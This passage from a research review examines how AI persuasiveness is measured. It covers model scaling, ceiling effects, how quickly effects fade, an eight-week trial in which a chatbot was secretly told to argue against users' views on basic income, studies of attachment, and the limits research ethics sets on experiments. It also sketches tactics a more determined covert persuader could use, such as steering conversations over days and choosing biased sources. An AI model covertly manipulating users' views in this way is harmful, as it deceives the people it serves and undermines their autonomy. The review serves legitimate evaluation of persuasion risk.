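The clearest flat curve of persuasion against model size comes from single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The developers of the two largest, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, hadn't published their size, so the researchers assumed 300 billion. They gave the other 22 models the same extra training in following instructions, so that differences in persuasion would reflect size as far as possible. 25,982 American adults read one message or none and rated the policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

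A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 percentage points (pp). Across the whole range, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 2.9 pp, but models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two largest. Of the five curves the researchers compared, a log-logistic curve fit best. It predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would be outperformed by less than 1 pp by a model with 3 trillion, and by 1.25 pp by a model with 30 trillion.

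That forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, which keeps rising, implies a gain of perhaps 5 percentage points over the same range. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its score from the others, the log-logistic curve did only slightly better than the power law, with an average error of 1.40 against 1.51. A log-logistic curve also always levels off eventually, so although it can describe a plateau among existing models, its forecast is weak evidence that larger models will stay on that plateau.

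The researchers also looked at why larger models did better. They scored every message on whether it was legible, on topic and in favour of the right side. Once they adjusted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasion, and the two largest models already had full marks. The researchers warn that their design can't establish that these qualities caused the difference. If they did, the small models were less persuasive because they couldn't write a coherent argument, and once a model could, a 200-word message gave it few ways to do better.

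A model can do more in a conversation, because it can answer objections and add information as the persuadee responds. In their 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. They measured a model's scale by its training compute, the number of calculations used in its main training. They also tested post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. The table shows how much several changes added to the persuasive effect.

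| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times more training compute, same post-training for each model | 1.8 |
| Ten times more training compute, developers' own post-training | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same estimated compute | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
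| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Second model picks the best reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Second model picks the best reply, developers' models | 0.6 |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Among models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the estimated gain from scale is 0.3 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so the curve could be flat or as steep as the others. Differences in post-training probably hide the effect of scale in this group. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were both less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o, although outside estimates put their compute at several times GPT-4o's or more. On the trend across all models, a hundred times more compute would add 3.2 pp, slightly less than OpenAI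 gained between two versions of GPT-4o.

These results are a reason to be careful with the phrase "stronger models". A model can be larger, or better at mathematics and programming, without any training that improves persuasion, so its persuasion score might be no higher than a weaker model's even if the test could register a higher one.

### Differences between frontier models

If a test had reached its ceiling, all strong models would score about the same and their order would change from one experiment to the next. But Chen and colleagues found a fairly stable order when they tested seven models from four companies in two experiments, one with 12,988 people in August 2025 and one with 6,157 in November. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest in both, Grok 4 generally came last, and the models from OpenAI and Google were in between. On the minimum wage in November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised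 the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7, with standard errors of 1.4. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, reports a similar order in the comparison with debaters and canvassers, where Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the strongest persuaders.

Chen and colleagues' two experiments also give a rough idea of whether newer models are more persuasive. Scores from the two aren't directly comparable, because in August every chatbot on a given issue argued for the same side, while in November each chatbot argued against the view of the person it was trying to persuade. But Grok 4 was in both experiments, so the table shows each model's lead over Grok 4, calculated from the published effects.

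| Developer and models | Lead on minimum wage, August → November (pp) | Lead on immigration, August → November (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 3.2 → 6.0 | 3.6 → 7.3 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | −1.0 → 3.8 | 0.2 → 3.8 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 1.4 → 2.9 | 2.1 → 3.2 |

All six leads grew. This is only suggestive, because each lead is uncertain by a point or two, the change of audience might have favoured some models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was Google's faster, lighter model rather than its strongest. Still, the pattern would be surprising if frontier models had all reached the same limit by late 2025.

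### Explaining a flat curve

Google DeepMind found no clear gain in manipulation for Gemini 3 Pro over earlier models. When a new model scores no higher than an old one, it may be no more persuasive, the task may be too limited to show the difference, or the participants may be unwilling to be swayed any further. These explanations predict different results in follow-up experiments, and more than one can be true at once.

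If models have stopped improving at persuasion, old and new ones should also tie in tests that leave more room for scores to rise, such as longer conversations or conversations with people who disagree. Researchers could then train the new model specifically to persuade. If its score rose, the tie would have come from how developers trained it, and participants could have been persuaded further. The two versions of GPT-4o show how much training can matter. Conversely, OpenAI's later models may have improved little at persuasion, since Import AI lists both GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 in the group behind Claude, though it doesn't give the distance between them.

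If the task is limiting the scores, stronger models should outscore weaker ones again on a different task, with the same kind of people and the same scale. Writing a single message seems to be a task with such a limit. GPT-4o's effect was 6.1 pp when people read its 200-word message and about 9 pp when they talked with it, so neither the people nor the scale had kept the effect at 6.1 pp.

If the limit lies in the participants, very different persuaders should reach the same score, and extra time or better arguments shouldn't raise it. So far, scores haven't converged. In the 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of persuadees who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. The 52% who still didn't support it may include many people whom no short chat could persuade. Experimenters could test this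 by giving the 52% a second conversation with a different strong persuader. If hardly any of them changed their minds, that would be good evidence of a limit in the people, at least for conversations of that length.

Scores can stop rising before persuasion reaches its limit. In the 2025 experiments, using a second model to pick the most promising reply raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 pp, from 7.3 pp, but that of the developers' models by only 0.6 pp, from 9.8 pp. People could still be moved well past 10 pp, since the best combination of methods in the same experiments reached 15.9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' models gained less because their replies are more consistent, which leaves the second model less to choose between.

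### Making room for higher scores

The simplest remedy is to recruit people who disagree. Chen and colleagues did this in November by asking each person's view first, with no neutral option, and then assigning the chatbot to the other side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* used the same approach for its single open conversation, which moved 1,406 people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about an eighth of the scale's range. People chosen for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time even if nobody talks to them, so this design needs a control group chosen in the same way. It also measures the effect on opponents, which is usually larger than the effect on the general public.

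How researchers score answers can also create a ceiling. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on five levels but counted only whether people supported the chatbot's side, mainly to make the results easier to interpret. Someone who moves from strong opposition to neutral then counts as unchanged, and someone who already agreed can't register any gain. The August sample included people who already agreed. The appendix gives results on the full scale, which avoid part of this problem.

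Testing models on harder positions is another option, but it can make differences between them harder to detect. In November, the chatbots were much less persuasive when they argued against the two policies than when they argued for them. Claude's effect was 11.8 pp against and 26.2 pp in favour, and Grok's was 7.9 pp and 16.9 pp. The gap between these two, the best and worst models, was about 4 pp against and 9 pp in favour, although Claude's effect was about one and a half times Grok's in both cases. An experiment needs far more people to detect the smaller gap.

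The logistic curve explains why, because its slope, σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), is greatest in the middle of the scale and small at either end. Persuaders of strength 0.6 and 0.35 differ by about 6 points with people who start at 50, but by less than 2 with people who start at 5. Very strong persuaders are easier to tell apart when people start low. Strengths of 4 and 8 differ by 25 points from a start of 5, but by only half a point from a start of 80. A test that could measure both today's models and much stronger ones would need positions that range from easy to hard, like the questions in a school exam.

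A latent-scale model works on the answers after the experiment instead. It estimates a persuader's strength as the change in z, the underlying leaning. A rise from 50 to 64 is 14 points and a rise from 80 to 88 is 8 points, but both correspond to a strength of about 0.6, so the two persuaders count as equals. Whether they should is partly a matter of judgment. The same choice comes up in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the single-message study. Increasing model size added fewer points on some issues than on others. The researchers give the example of a doubling in size that adds 1 pp on an issue where messages work well and 0.5 pp on one where they work badly. These gains differ in points but may be the same as a share of the average effect on each issue.

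Latent-scale models magnify noise near the ends of the scale. A move from 98 to 99 counts for slightly more than a move from 50 to 66, so a small, careless movement of the slider can look like powerful persuasion. An answer of exactly 100 corresponds to an infinite leaning, so the model has to treat it as somewhere above a certain point. If two persuaders both bring nearly everyone to 100, no calculation from those answers can show which persuader was stronger.

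Researchers can also measure whether people will give up money or put in effort. The quiz study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, argues that stated attitudes and intentions may not fully capture what changes behaviour. In its quiz, people who gave in to a false argument lost the bonus for that question. Many people who would move a slider won't give up money, so a better persuader has more room to score higher. In the donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 pp more than the canvassers did, and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pp more, as a share of the £1 bonus. But nobody could give more than £1, so anyone who would have given £5 after talking to AI and £1 after talking to a canvasser gave £1 in either case. A larger bonus would fix that but make the study more expensive.

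Tests of whether people will give up time or money measure a different effect from tests of attitudes, though, not just a larger one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work on petitions, in which effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and conversations full of information did less to produce political action. A model that has levelled off on attitudes might still be improving at getting people to act, or the other way round, so researchers need to measure both.

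Larger samples help detect small differences. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. The 2025 conversation experiments, with almost 77,000 people, detected gains from both interaction and personalisation. The studies differ in other ways, but sample size probably explains part of the difference in results, at least for personalisation, where the gain was under half a point.

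Halving the difference an experiment needs to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 2 × s² × (2.8/δ)² people, where s is the SD left over after adjusting for starting attitudes. If s is 15, detecting the estimated 1.6 pp gain from ten times more compute takes about 1,400 people per group, and detecting the 0.43 pp gain from personalisation takes about 19,000. For people who start at 80, detecting the half-point gap between persuaders of strength 4 and 8 takes about 14,000 per group, even though the second is twice as strong. In the 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, and say that their samples were the largest that the recruitment pool, timetable and budget allowed.

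None of these remedies can prove in advance that a test would detect a persuader far stronger than any yet built, because researchers have no such persuader to try it on. But they can weaken an existing one by known amounts. The 2026 studies did this by slowing an AI down, and its score dropped by 4.2 pp. Experimenters could also limit replies to, say, 50, 150, 300 and 600 words and see where extra words stop raising the score. They could then repeat the series with twice as much time. If reading speed is the limit, the score should level off at a higher word limit.

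## What changes when exposure lasts weeks instead of minutes?

The usual chat in a persuasion experiment lasts about 15 minutes, but many people use the same AI assistant every day for months. Over that time, an AI could earn someone's trust before arguing for anything, remember what they said last week, and return to a subject after a first attempt had failed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that participants in persuasion studies often meet the AI for the first time in the experiment, so they have no expectations of it and no chance to adapt to it. Hölbling and colleagues call for longer studies, noting that marketing and political campaigns also tend to work by repetition. Experiments with a single chat could therefore underestimate an AI's ability to persuade.

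An experiment could also overstate an AI's influence, because researchers pay participants for their attention. Someone earning £12 an hour may read 1,760 words about rail fares when they would otherwise have stopped after the first line.

### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the persuadees from their study of expert human persuaders to take a follow-up survey. Of the 4,055 people in the attitude studies, 2,782 rated their issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9), which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4).

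The researchers didn't preregister the follow-up, meaning they didn't publish a plan for it before collecting the answers. This left more room for choices that happen to favour a result, though they limited this by reusing the preregistered statistical models from the original studies. People who had talked with AI came back at about the same rate as people who had talked with a human, so differences in who came back probably don't explain AI's remaining lead.

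About 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect. The intervals are too wide to show which lasts better, since as much as a quarter of either effect could have remained. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, and AI's long, rapid messages may leave less time to think of objections.

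In the donation study, persuadees received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, but the charity still had the money from the first. A vote or a bank transfer is equally final, so a fading effect matters less to a persuader who needs one action at a chosen moment than to one who needs lasting agreement.

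More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward Trump. That shift was weaker but still evident a month later.

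In a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, then tracked the effect on their opinions over several surveys. The chatbot either argued that social media was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The table combines these results.

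| Conversation | Time since | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| GPT-4o on British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbot on social media | 8 weeks | 35% (not significant) |
| Chatbot on social media | 9 weeks | 16% (not significant) |
| Several AI models on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% (not significant) |

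If an effect shrank by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. Much more of AI's effect remained, so most of it seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts far longer. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. In the pilot, the effect on a belief about facts lasted longest. Eight weeks later, participants were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 SD.

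Fading also affects what repetition could achieve. Suppose each conversation adds e points and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Just after a long series of conversations, the total approaches

e × (1 + r + r² + …) = e/(1 − r)

With e = 12.9 and 40% of the effect surviving from month to month, a monthly chat would hold the effect at about 21 points. Losing 60% a month is roughly losing 20% a week, so a weekly chat would raise the effect to 12.9/0.2, or about 65 points, which is further than most people could move on the scale. The true figure is surely lower, since a second conversation would repeat some of the arguments from the first and win over fewer people. Nobody has measured how much lower, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

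### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In their main experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla spread persuasion over two months of ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and e-mailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit participants. The people who enrolled spent four weeks doing paid tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get used to it. Those who already used another AI could bring a file describing their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose slightly over the four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

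The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without that instruction. The remaining 632 also used the chatbot without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

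UBI was meant to be an easy case because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work or money. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for such conversations and add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was to leave the subject alone. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and when a mention in a closing paragraph seemed forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

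Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no measure of support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden arguments grew over time.

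The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about UBI. The researchers had expected the topic to come up at least once for almost everyone in the hidden-argument group, but after five weeks it had for only a third. They then gave all three groups an economics news story and a list of suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, UBI came up in only 3.4% of the hidden-argument group's conversations.

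Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected people only through those conversations, dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on the people it reached (calculated before rounding). That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard the arguments in an average of 1.9 conversations, compared with 0.8 for those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

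The arguments were also short. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants in the hidden-argument group had an average of about 2.2 conversations that mentioned UBI, so a typical participant saw roughly 120 words of argument over eight weeks, just over half as many as in the single open chat. But the effect was about a tenth as large, so word count can't fully explain the difference either.

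Some of the effect had probably faded before the final survey. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD among people who'd had a conversation with an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the main results, and people who discuss money often may differ from those who don't. But it fits the rapid fading in the follow-up surveys.

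Participants in the hidden-argument group noticed the persuasion a little. They rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias, compared with 1.55 and 1.28 SD higher for the open conversation. They trusted the platform as much as the other participants did and used it about as often, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or to keep using it after the study.

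### What a more determined persuader could try

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that chatbots may be unable to persuade covertly to the extent that many people fear. Their experiment is good evidence about what happens when a company quietly adds one cautious instruction to a general-purpose chatbot. It doesn't show the most an AI could do over eight weeks, because this chatbot raised the subject at most once per conversation, didn't raise it at all in most conversations, and had no training in persuasion beyond what its developers had given it.

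Most participants also never used the most persuasive model available. They talked to DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and only 28% ever switched to Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with one open conversation about UBI, DeepSeek moved attitudes by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. Almost two thirds of the group received arguments against UBI, which were weaker than those in favour because they often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

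A persuader with fewer restrictions could steer a conversation toward the subject instead of waiting for it to come up. It could ask about someone's money worries on Monday, tell them about a similar family on Wednesday and mention the policy only on Friday. It could also choose which sources to show. In the social media pilot, the researchers instructed the chatbot to search for evidence for its own side, and the effect was five times that of the UBI arguments. That comparison can't isolate the effect of biased sources, because the researchers also paid people to discuss the topic.

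Velez and his co-authors point out that arguing harder has a commercial cost, because users who detect the manipulation may leave. They took 437 opening messages from the experiment, generated a reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction, and had a model trained on human preferences score it against the stealthy reply. The model scored the stealthy reply higher in 67% of cases. But an AI's ability to persuade includes how far it can push before people object, and this experiment tested only one level of pressure. Scammers also don't need most people to stay, because they make their money from the few who pay.

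Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Participants earned money for using the chatbot, the researchers added prompts to talk about economics, and people don't vote along party lines on UBI. The effect could be even smaller for abortion or a presidential candidate. So 0.034 SD may overestimate what the same instruction would do in a commercial chatbot, even though it may be far below what an AI could do with eight weeks of someone's time.

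The experiment also provides little evidence about how long such effects last. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. As a result, they also have no later measurement of the open conversation's effect, which was large enough to track over time.

Researchers could learn more about persuasive ability by varying how much persuasion people receive. Within the limits of research ethics, one group might hear a sentence a week, another a sentence a day and a third a full argument every few days. If the effect stopped growing as exposure increased, that would be some evidence of a limit. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations, could help with the analysis because it links more than 30,000 conversational turns to measurements of persuasion after each session.

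### What repeated use does to trust and attachment

Most longer trials measure conditions that might help a persuader, such as whether people feel close to an AI and follow its advice, rather than trying to persuade anyone of a particular view. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial of the companion chatbot Replika, cites earlier research suggesting that people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with an AI. If so, a 14-minute persuasion test ends long before such a relationship could have any effect.

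In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third had neither. Feelings of closeness rose by 0.15 scale points per session, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness by 0.14 each, and willingness to follow its advice by 0.08. These changes are modest, between 0.08 and 0.19 SD per session, but they occurred within a week.

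Personalisation made little difference to them. In the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the non-personalised one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. Another possible reason is that the personalised versions had different instructions, since the one with a memory had nothing stored on the first day. By the fifth session the gap had narrowed considerably.

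Everyone in this trial used a chatbot every day, so no comparison group shows how ratings would have changed without the repetition. The topic also changed daily, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better than others. The rise in willingness to follow advice is consistent with familiarity making an AI more persuasive, but following welcome advice about a friendship is different from giving up a political opinion.

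In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 talked with it once and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

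At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. At the end of the study, 44% of the daily users chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing this were twice those of people who had talked with it once.

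The trial also found that after a month of daily conversations, people who had talked with warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious than people who had talked with cold versions. Among people who had a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. So a test with one conversation can miss a change of belief that a month of conversations produces.

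This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the daily or the single-conversation study. Second, the single conversation took place a month before the final questions, so its effect might already have faded. In that case, repetition would maintain a belief that one conversation can create. That would still matter in practice, but it wouldn't show that an AI gains any new power to persuade over a month.

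People felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and the warmest version was less popular than a moderately warm one. As in the five-day trial, the AI's memory of earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. In these trials, repeated contact changed how people felt about an AI more than personal information did.

Neither trial tried to persuade participants after weeks of growing trust. The UBI experiment came closest, because participants had used the platform for twelve weeks before the open conversation. But they had that conversation with a separate chatbot inside the survey, which may not have benefited from any trust in the familiar one. Participants who trusted the platform more at the start seemed to move further in response to the hidden arguments, by 0.060 SD compared with 0.021, but that difference could easily be due to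 chance. A direct test would give everyone the same persuasive conversation, half with a familiar assistant and half with a new one.

### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments like those with the debaters measure only acceptance, because participants are certain to receive the message. They leave out getting people's attention, which Simon considers harder. Counting the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they found traditional methods much easier to scale, because so few people can be brought into a conversation with a chatbot.

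Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters on behalf of a group supporting the liberal candidate. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If one in ten of them had changed their vote, the campaign would have gained about 1,000 votes, which could decide only a very close election.

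Other campaigns had similar results. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at one texting firm puts the reply rate at 5% to 10%, but also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Tadepalli reports that in the campaign with a 1.7% reply rate, between 10% and 20% of those who replied continued the conversation for an hour or more. That is far longer than a laboratory chat, but at most about three in every thousand voters texted stayed that long.

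According to NPR, a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers, so these reply rates don't measure how well AI attracts attention. Voters also receive so many political texts that they may ignore even a good one. The campaigns do show that an AI that persuades well in conversation can have little effect on an electorate, but nobody has yet properly tested whether AI could write an opening message that many more people would answer.

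Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the results of the November midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, we might expect the polls to have underestimated Republicans instead. This is weak evidence against AI persuasion, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections. Even a successful texting campaign on the scale of Wisconsin's would have an effect too small to detect when polls are off by four points.

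His evidence from foreign influence operations is more informative about reach. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and many had the AI write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operators had strong motives and few scruples, and they still couldn't find an audience. But the report came out in 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

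People seldom bring up politics with chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. At that rate, 100 million conversations would still include 500,000 on the subject, fifty times the number of people who replied in Wisconsin, and the users would have chosen to discuss it. A company that controls a popular chatbot can therefore get attention much more easily than a campaign that has to text strangers.

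The shortage of attention may also ease as people spend more time with AI. In a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Chen and colleagues judged the threat to democracy to be small at the time, but expected it to grow as people used chatbots more. If people do use them more, an AI could gain influence without becoming any better at persuasion.

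Low reach is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive an AI is. It also doesn't protect people whose jobs require them to read an AI's reasoning, such as officials who use one to draft policy or researchers who check whether one is safe to release. An experiment that pays people to read what an AI writes is fairly realistic for these officials and researchers, except that they may talk with the AI for months.

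## Which experiments does research ethics rule out?

Someone who wants to persuade people for money or power can pretend to love them, frighten them, isolate them from their friends and continue for a year. Research ethics rules out doing most of this to volunteers, so researchers can't directly measure how well an AI would do it. The experiments they are allowed to run may still provide indirect evidence, because an AI probably uses many of the same skills to talk people out of a false belief as to talk them into one.

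### The rules and where they come from

A 1974 American law created a commission to set out ethical principles for research on people. Its *Belmont Report* (1979) refers to past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, which left poor black men with syphilis untreated so that researchers could observe the disease. The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits, and justice means choosing participants fairly.

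Respect for persons requires informed consent. People must understand what a study involves and what its risks are, and agree freely, without threats or excessive rewards. Researchers often need to hide the purpose of a persuasion experiment, because people who know it may answer differently. The *Belmont Report* allows this if the study couldn't work otherwise, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and researchers plan to explain everything afterwards where appropriate (debriefing). Researchers must never hide a risk to get people to take part.

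*Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines minimal risk. The harm or discomfort researchers expect must be no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine physical and psychological tests. Daily life includes advertisements and political arguments, so a chat about rail fares easily qualifies. An institutional review board, a committee that checks studies before they start, applies these rules.

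Some studies are exempt from most of the rules. According to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, an exempt intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. An advisory committee of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in *Attachment B* (2017), interprets "brief" as a few hours at most, all on one day. Participants must also be adults who agree in advance to any deception. One official example of an exempt intervention is deciding how to divide a small sum of cash with someone else, which is close to what people did in the donation study.

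A study that isn't exempt may still get approval after a fuller review, and some boards are stricter than others. Two boards ruled that the eight-week trial of hidden arguments about universal basic income was exempt. Other countries have their own committees, and Google DeepMind has an internal one chaired by independent academics.

### What the rules keep out of a test

The table gives a rough guide to how these rules affect persuasion experiments.

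| Condition | What boards may allow | What they are unlikely to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Giving up a bonus of a few pounds | Losing savings, health or a job |
| Duration | Weeks of conversation with an AI | An attempt to do lasting harm to someone's attitudes or behaviour |
| Deception | Hiding the purpose and explaining it later | Hiding serious risks |
| Participants | Adults who can consent | People chosen because they are easy to manipulate |
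| Isolation | A private chat that anyone can leave | Cutting someone off from friends or advice |
| Threats | Arguments that appeal to fear | Threats of harm to make someone comply |
| Intimacy | A friendly chatbot that people know is an AI | A pretended romance that ends in a request for money |

Research ethics most clearly limits the stakes of an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they use low-level harm as a stand-in, such as participants giving up part of a small bonus for a food supplement that doesn't exist. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the £1 donations in their study as low-stakes. They could have offered more, but a £100 bonus for each of the 2,888 participants would have cost £288,800, and an ethics board might have considered it an excessive reward. Participants would still have been deciding what to do with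 money the researchers had given them rather than their own savings.

Research ethics limits how long an experiment's effects may last only when those effects are harmful. The University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* excludes any project that attempts to cause significant long-term negative change in someone's behaviour, including their attitudes. An experiment to test whether an AI can do lasting harm by persuasion would attempt to cause such a change. Debriefing is also a problem, because once researchers have corrected a false belief that they caused, they can no longer find out how long it would have lasted.

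The *Belmont Report* warns against choosing participants because illness or poverty makes them easy to manipulate. Fraudsters seek out such people. Researchers can study vulnerable groups if they can justify it, but "they would be easier to persuade" is a poor justification for a study that might harm them.

Participants can also leave at any time, which rules out real isolation and makes most threats pointless. Excluding isolation limits a test of persuasion more than excluding threats does, since threats are coercion rather than persuasion. An abuser may convince a victim that her friends have turned against her, so that nobody is left to question what he tells her. A volunteer who hears the same thing from a chatbot can phone a friend as soon as the session ends.

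An example from the HHS committee shows that even a little false intimacy can disqualify a study from the exemption. Students use a simulated dating app, where a member of the research team poses as a date and rejects them. They have agreed in advance that the researchers will withhold some information, but the committee still expects many of them to feel shame and humiliation, even when they learn the truth. A pretend romance lasting months would be far harder to justify. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship and romance to future work.

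Ethical concerns also limit the sharing of data from these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, where some of Hackenburg's co-authors work, doesn't allow researchers to share conversation transcripts with third parties. The transcripts often contain personal data, and anyone who also had the measured changes in attitude could use them to train a more persuasive model. The immediate danger may be small, because training on 9,000 successful conversations brought no clear gain in the 2025 experiments, but a better training method might get more out of the same data. The policy also prevents outside researchers from using most of the transcripts to look for stronger methods of persuasion. A test would need those methods to show the most an AI can do.

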